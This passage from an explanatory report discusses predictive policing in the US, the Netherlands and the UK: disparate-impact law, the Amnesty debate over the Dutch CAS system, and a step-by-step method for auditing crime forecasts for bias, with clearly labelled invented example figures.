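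Disparate-impact rules go further by restricting unjustified practices that have unequal effects, whatever their purpose. Federal regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 long applied such a rule to police forces that received federal money. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could no longer enforce those regulations in court, so enforcement depended on the government. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations.

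Some state laws still provide a remedy. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue state and local governments over methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour, national origin or gender. It doesn't cover age. A Chicago resident could use it to challenge a forecast's racial effects, but not the extra patrols it led to in districts with young populations.

Strict scrutiny may also apply to corrections that use race explicitly, like the one Berk and colleagues tested on arraignment data, even if they are meant to reduce a racial gap. Measuring the gap is much safer legally, because a police force can test for racial effects without giving the model anyone's race.

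### Whether to ban place-based prediction

Amnesty International wants bans that go further than the EU's. *Automated Racism*, its 2025 UK report, found that 32 British police forces had used geographic crime prediction and 11 had used tools that score individuals. The report called for a ban on both. According to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026), Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026, arguing that such systems are discriminatory and can give misleading results.

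Amnesty had earlier criticised CAS in particular, and Van Weel summarised its concerns for the Tweede Kamer: the system could absorb and amplify existing prejudice, its reasoning was unclear, its combination of large datasets amounted to unlawful mass surveillance, and nobody knew what it contributed to safety. The evidence most directly supports the concerns about unclear reasoning and unknown safety benefits. Officers could not see which variables had led CAS to highlight a square, and the pilot found no reduction in burglary. The surveillance objection is harder to sustain for the last version, which used only anonymised police records, though these still included where suspects lived.

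The police defend the system first by pointing to a shortage of officers. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* argues that police teams, not the system, decide where officers go, and that data can reveal the problem behind a pattern, as in central Utrecht in 2018, when the data pointed to break-ins in parking garages. Van Weel added that CAS never scored a person, that officers could not stop someone based on a risk score alone, and that the system had helped several teams. He saw no need for restrictions beyond those in the AI Act.

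Human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Officers need a separate legal reason to stop someone, but a forecast still affects how many people they encounter in each neighbourhood. Local staff who "enriched" the CAS forecasts during the pilot mostly looked for past crimes that confirmed them. Biased crime records could therefore shape a forecast and then appear to confirm it.

A ban would not remove biased records from police work. Before CAS, Amsterdam planned patrols from "gut feeling" and maps of past crimes, according to Willems, and a force that gives up its software can return to both. Amnesty's position is stronger if software makes officers less willing to question a patrol plan, or makes it easier to concentrate patrols on the same squares for years. The police would have their strongest argument if a trial showed that forecasts prevent more crime than ordinary maps do,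 without adding to unequal stops. The Dutch pilot provides no such evidence, and it did not measure the ethnicity of the people officers stopped or the burden on residents of the marked squares.

The UK government is nevertheless planning a larger system. In August 2025, it announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive map that would predict where crime is likely in England and Wales, and it aims to have the map running by 2030. The map would combine data from the police, councils and social services, including the behaviour patterns of known offenders. The government hopes it will help police intervene before knife crime and antisocial behaviour escalate.

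Britain is also testing person-based prediction. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The limits of predictive policing* contrasts CAS, which scored areas, with a UK pilot that uses sensitive personal data to identify the people most likely to commit a crime. The crime map is officially about places, but it would use far more information about individuals than the last version of CAS did. If it showed officers which known offender had raised an area's score, it would be close to a person-based tool.

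## What a fairness audit of such a model has to examine

British police have a legal duty to find out whether a forecast is biased, but the court in *Bridges* did not say how. An auditor has to know what police do with the forecast before choosing a measure of error, and error rates mean little until someone has checked the crime records and population counts behind them.

| Step | Data needed | What would count as failure | What it can't show |
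|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | Logs of patrols, stops and visits in flagged and unflagged areas | The force can't say what officers do in flagged areas, or stops rise there and crime doesn't fall | Whether residents want the patrols |
| 2. Crime records | A victim survey by area, and logs of calls to police | Recording rates differ enough to change which areas the model flags | Offences without victims; differences within a survey district |
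| 3. Population counts | True head counts at some places, with ages and ethnicities | Coverage falls as one group's share rises | Coverage at other places and hours |
| 4. Proxies | The model's inputs, each area's ethnic makeup, and the means to retrain | An input widens a gap between groups but adds little accuracy | Whether an accurate input predicts crime or only police records |
| 5. Errors by group | Forecasts and later crimes for every area; residents and people present, by group | One group bears clearly more of the error that does harm | Whom officers choose to stop |
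| 6. Age and ethnicity jointly | Counts of each age band within each ethnic group | A combined group has a gap that separate comparisons hide | How officers treat individuals in that group |
| 7. Repeated use | Daily flags, patrol times, and how police learned of each crime | Patrols concentrate without a matching rise in crimes the public reports | What would have happened without the system, unless some patrols are random |

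### What police do with a flag

*Validation and verification* (2025), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, tells forces to weigh false alarms and misses by their consequences. A force can tolerate quite a few false alarms if each one means that an extra postcode gets anti-burglary leaflets, but it should tolerate very few misses if a miss puts someone at risk of death or serious harm.

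The same map can therefore need different tests depending on how the police use it. If they use it to offer free locks, the people who lose out live in areas the model missed, so the auditor should compare false negative rates. If they use it to decide where to search people, the false positive rate matters more. An ordinary patrol can prevent a burglary and also lead to an unnecessary search, so the auditor has to report both rates. A patrol may also benefit and burden different people on the same street, for example by protecting a 60-year-old shopkeeper and searching a 17-year-old outside the shop.

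An auditor can't tell from patrol logs whether people think this trade-off is worthwhile. Community input would help, and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* recommends including it from the outset.

### Checking the records and the counts

A victim survey shows how much crime people report, but police don't record every report. Wu and Frias-Martinez describe earlier research in Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. If victims report 40% of crimes and police record 75% of those reports, only 30% of crimes reach the data. An auditor who asked victims only whether they had called the police would miss the reports that police didn't record. Comparing the survey with both call logs and recorded crimes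 can separate those reports from crimes that victims never reported.

Surveys are also too small to estimate the reporting rate in a single map cell. The Bogotá survey reached roughly 500 people per district. In a district where 13% of them were victims, the estimate of the reporting rate rests on about 65 people. If 28% of those victims reported the crime, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 39%. To test whether this uncertainty matters much, an auditor can correct the crime counts using each end of that range, rerun the forecast, and see whether the model flags the same areas both times.

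For ambient population, the auditor needs a coverage test like the one in North Carolina, at the scale the model uses. A supplier's own assurance may not be enough. Coston and colleagues report that SafeGraph judged its data "well-sampled" from national totals, although some neighbourhoods had four times as many devices as residents. True counts are hard to find outside elections. Coston and colleagues considered sports matches, where stadiums track attendance closely, but nobody has precise data on the crowd's ages and ethnicities, and fans who gather in the car park distort the count.

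An audit has to check the date of the age data. People aged 15 to 24 in a 2011 census were 25 to 34 by 2021, so in a district where few people moved, the old figures would show a young population that had since grown up.

### Can the inputs predict ethnicity?

To test for proxies, the auditor trains a second model on the same inputs, but has it predict each area's ethnic makeup instead of its crime. With m_i for the minority share of area i, m̂_i for the prediction and m̄ for the average share, the usual score is

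R² = 1 − Σ(m_i − m̂_i)² / Σ(m_i − m̄)²

The second model should predict the minority's share of residents, not the number of minority residents. It should be flexible enough to find combinations of inputs that predict this share, and the auditor should test it on whole neighbourhoods left out of training, since adjoining areas tend to be alike.

The auditor then repeats the test without age structure, then without ambient population, then without both. If R² falls from, say, 0.55 with all the inputs to 0.35 without age structure, age structure carries information about ethnicity that the other inputs lack. If R² stays at 0.55, the other inputs already carry that information, and removing age structure won't remove it from the model.

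A high R² doesn't prove that the forecast depends on ethnicity. As *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out, a model may make no use of a potential proxy, for example because it doesn't help to predict the outcome. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) therefore defines a proxy as a part of the model that both influences the output and is associated with the protected characteristic. In a linear model with forecast f, an auditor could take a part p, such as the young share times its coefficient, and calculate

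influence = Var(p) / Var(f)  and  association = corr(p, m)²

An input that is strongly correlated with ethnicity but accounts for 1% of the variation in forecasts matters less than one that is weakly correlated with it but accounts for 40%. A part of the model can also combine several inputs, such as the share of young people minus the share of students.

For a more complicated model, *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* proposes changing the suspected proxy and observing the effect on the output. For example, an auditor could raise every district's young share by five percentage points and count how many more districts the model flags. This works even if a supplier keeps the code secret, as long as the auditor can enter test data. However, some altered districts couldn't exist. A retirement village where a third of residents are 20 is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's forecast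 for it means little.

### Retraining without age structure or ambient population

The most informative test is an ablation test, which trains the forecast four times: with all its inputs, without age structure, without ambient population, and without both. Blanking out a variable in the finished model isn't enough, because a retrained model can shift weight to related inputs, and a police force that dropped the variable would be using the retrained model.

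Each version should flag areas with the same total population, or the comparison will partly reflect how many people each version flags. The auditor should also test all four on the same later period. Here are invented results for a city where the minority is 25% of residents and every version flags areas containing 15% of residents:

| Version | Later crimes in flagged areas | Minority in flagged areas | Majority in flagged areas | Gap (points) |
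|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 30% | 24% | 12% | 12 |
| Without age structure | 29% | 18% | 14% | 4 |
| Without ambient population | 24% | 27% | 11% | 16 |
| Without both | 19% | 21% | 13% | 8 |

Adding age structure to a model that already has ambient population raises the share of crime it catches by one percentage point and triples the gap. Without ambient population, adding age structure raises that share by five points, so it may help mainly by indicating where crowds gather. Adding ambient population to a model that has neither raises the share by ten points and halves the gap. This force has a good case for keeping ambient population and dropping age structure.

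The one-point gain might be due to chance. In a test period with 1,000 crimes, it amounts to ten crimes. Suppose the two versions differ on 60 crimes, with one correctly predicting 35 of them and the other 25. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The auditor should also train each version several times, since the Bristol results varied a lot between runs.

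An ablation test can mislead in two ways. First, if the model includes several years of past crime, removing age structure may change almost nothing, because past crime already reflects much of the same pattern. That result would show that age structure is unnecessary, but the model could still contain proxies. Second, age structure may look useful partly because it predicts where officers patrol and record crime. Repeating the test using only crimes that the public reported would help to reveal this.

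### When a variable is both a proxy and a real predictor

Age structure can predict crime and ethnicity at once. If young people offend more, and one ethnic group is younger, both relations are real. An auditor can partly separate them by adding the minority share, m, to a test version of the model:

ln λ = … + β₁y + β₂m

If the live model leaves out m, the coefficient on the young share, y, becomes roughly β₁ + β₂δ, where δ is the rise in m that goes with each extra point of y. Suppose the coefficient on y is 0.05 in the live model and 0.02 in the test version. Then 0.02 reflects differences between districts with the same ethnic makeup, and the other 0.03 comes from the link between age and ethnicity. That 0.03 could reflect poverty, heavier patrols or an undercount of the people present, so it doesn't show that ethnicity causes crime. But it is the part of the coefficient that is hardest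 to defend as an effect of age.

A developer could keep only the 0.02 by fitting the model with m and then using the city's average m for every district when making forecasts. In the United States, using race this way could raise the same legal problem as the adjustment Berk and colleagues tested.

No statistical test settles whether the remaining use is acceptable. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* lets an analyst exempt an input whose use is justified, and *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) leaves the choice of which proxies are inappropriate to a "normative judgment". The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, draft rules from a group at New York University's law school, is stricter. It would stop police from buying systems that use protected characteristics or proxies for them, unless necessary for a non-discriminatory purpose. It adds that lawmakers might allow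 age, but not race, in a tool that assesses the risk of reoffending. Taken literally, a ban on proxies could rule out the use of past crime in a segregated city, leaving little data for forecasting.

A better approach is to compare how many more crimes fall inside flagged areas when the model uses an input with how many more minority residents come under extra patrols. In the invented city, using age structure puts ten more crimes out of 1,000 inside flagged areas, and 6% more of the minority population under extra patrols. That is a poor trade-off, especially if patrols lead to searches. If using age structure put 100 more crimes inside flagged areas, and a trial had shown that patrols prevent such crimes, the police force would have a much stronger argument for using it. The force would still have to show that no input with less unequal effects would work as well.

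### Who bears a patrol?

Comparing errors by group requires deciding who belongs to an area. Suppose a model flags District A for evening patrols but not District B:

| | In A (flagged) | In B (not flagged) | Share exposed to patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority residents | 200 | 3,000 | 6% |
| Majority residents | 1,800 | 3,000 | 38% |
| Minority people present | 6,000 | 2,200 | 73% |
| Majority people present | 4,000 | 1,800 | 69% |

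Suppose the model sends all patrols to area A and none to area B. Area A has 2,000 residents, 10% of them from the minority, but 10,000 people are there in the evening, 60% of them from the minority. Area B has 6,000 residents, 50% of them from the minority, and 4,000 people are there in the evening, 55% of them from the minority. If the audit counts residents, the majority is six times as exposed to the patrols as the minority, but if it counts the people present in the evening, the minority is slightly more exposed.

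If patrols lead to searches, the people present are the better population base, because officers search whoever is there. Residents are the better base when the harm is living with police outside your home or the benefit is a faster response to a burglary. The four population-weighted measures from the US cities work with either base, and an auditor should publish both versions when a patrol affects both groups. The auditor also needs data on stops, because neither version shows which of the people present officers choose to stop.

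The result for people present is sensitive to estimation error, though. With only two districts, the minority is more exposed whenever its share of the crowd is higher in A than in B, and here the estimated shares are 60% and 55%. If the estimate for A were six points too high, the sign would reverse again. An error that large is quite plausible because phone data rarely include ethnicity, so the auditor should report how large an error would overturn the finding.

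DSSG's *Welcome to Aequitas*, the documentation for a widely known audit toolkit, lists the data needed to audit errors in a system that selects individuals: everyone's relevant characteristics, which individuals the system selected, and outcomes for everyone, selected or not. If the audit will help choose a model, the selections must date from after that model was trained. For a crime map, this means keeping the forecasts and later crimes for every area, along with resident and ambient population counts by group. Outcomes in unflagged areas will depend heavily on what the public reports, since fewer officers are there to see crimes.

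The College of Policing also warns forces not to judge forecasts of rare events by accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. In the Dutch burglary data, for example, an average Amsterdam square had a 1.4% chance of a burglary in a fortnight, so a map that never predicted one would have been about 98.6% accurate.

### Why some fairness criteria conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its members in areas where police record a crime. Weighting areas by the group's population, the correctly flagged share is p(1 − FNR) and the wrongly flagged share is (1 − p)FPR, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Precision is the first divided by the sum of both. Rearranging gives

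FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, a forecast can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate for both, unless it produces no false positives or no true positives. Suppose the base rates are 20% and 10%, and both groups have a precision of 50% and a false negative rate of 40%. The false positive rates must then be 15% and 6.7%. Statistical parity fails too, because 24% of the first group and 12% of the second are in flagged areas.

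Equalizing the false positive rates by lowering the first group's to 6.7%, at the same precision, would make the model miss crime affecting 73% of the group's exposed members instead of 40%. That trade-off might be worthwhile if flags lead mostly to fruitless searches, but not if they bring protection from violence. Northpointe and ProPublica reached opposite conclusions about the fairness of COMPAS largely because they chose different criteria.

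The size of the conflict also depends on which population the audit counts. If police record a crime in District A but not in B, the base rates are 6% and 38% among residents, but 73% and 69% among the people present. The criteria would therefore conflict sharply in an audit based on residents and hardly at all in one based on the people present. If unequal recording created the difference in base rates, even a forecast with equal error rates would be fair only when measured against biased records.

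Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, found no consensus on which fairness measure to use. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, in *FairnessLab*, go further and argue that no standard group measure is morally appropriate in every context, and that in some contexts none of them is. A force should choose its main measure based on the action it plans, before seeing the results. Otherwise it can pick whichever measure makes the model look fair.

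### Age and ethnicity together

Separate comparisons by age and by ethnicity can both show equal treatment even when groups defined by age and ethnicity together are treated very unequally. Suppose a city has equal numbers of young minority, older minority, young majority and older majority residents. Extra patrols cover the areas where 30% of young minority and 30% of older majority residents live, but only 10% of each of the other two groups. Young and older residents are then equally exposed, at 20%, and so are minority and majority residents. Yet a young minority resident is three times as likely as a young majority resident to live in a patrolled area.

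Finding this gap requires counts of each age band within each ethnic group, not just separate totals for age and ethnicity. The people present in a place usually aren't counted by age or ethnicity, so an auditor may need street surveys or observers at a sample of places.

Five age bands and five ethnic groups make 25 combinations. If an auditor tests them all at the usual 5% significance level, one or two would probably show a "significant" gap by chance. Some groups will also be tiny in most areas. The auditor should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, starting with the young people whom police search most often and the older minority residents whom phone data may undercount.

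### What changes after months of use

A model that passes a fairness audit at launch can fail one later. In the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate in four of the eight scenarios on the first day. By day 300, a simple density map based on a long crime history was the most accurate in six. Patrols also became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every PredPol scenario.

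The racial gap sometimes shrank because patrols were shifting from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's and passed through equality on the way. An auditor who measured only the size of the gap on one day could mistake this for an improvement. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the algorithm used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes. Auditors should therefore track which group gets more patrols, and by how much, for each set of offences the algorithm uses. *FairSense* (2025), a method for simulating fairness over time, measures the average and largest increases in unequal police allocation between districts.

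Simulations depend on their assumptions, and Semsar and colleagues left out any effect of patrols on crime. A trial before launch can't fill that gap. The College of Policing advises forces to test a tool with a few users on live data, while making sure the results don't affect the public. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the trial can't reveal a feedback loop, because the tool's predictions don't change where police patrol.

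The force therefore has to keep checking the model after launch, as the Netherlands Court of Audit recommended in 2022. It could send a small share of patrols, perhaps 5%, to randomly chosen areas. The number of crimes officers find there per hour would give a comparison that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. The force should also decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model. The Policing Project's draft would require police to halt a system if monitoring shows that its benefits don't justify its costs.

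### Where published standards are silent

Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) write in *RUDI* that a lack of national guidance leaves police to develop algorithms in an exploratory way. The College of Policing filled part of this gap in its June 2025 guidance, where it tells forces to test tools on their own data, compare results for groups at risk of bias, and consider people who are under-represented in the training data. The College doesn't specify whether forces should count a group's members where they live or where they spend their time.

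The standard that Dutch auditors applied to CAS has a similar gap. The Netherlands Court of Audit's full Dutch-language report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), lists 24 questions about models and data, including whether choices in the model create bias, whether the data contain bias, and whether the data are representative of the intended use. An auditor could examine a population count under the question about representativeness, but none of the questions is specifically about which population a forecast uses or how well the data cover it.

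That omission may have mattered. The auditors named the police among six organisations whose algorithms used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality or anything derived from it. Yet according to the justice minister's later answers, CAS was still using neighbourhood statistics on age, households and income that year. The report warns that characteristics such as low literacy or mosque attendance can reveal ethnicity, but an area's age structure is a less obvious proxy and is easy to overlook if the checklist doesn't mention it.

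The Policing Project comes closest to addressing the people present. Its draft would have suppliers provide test results showing accuracy across the demographic groups "present in the deployment environment", and it defines the location of a place-based system as wherever enforcement has changed in response to the system. But the draft's rules on assessment and equity don't explain how to count the people there, so a supplier could probably comply using a census of residents. The group is still revising the draft, which its *AI Governance Framework* (2025) describes as an early work in progress.
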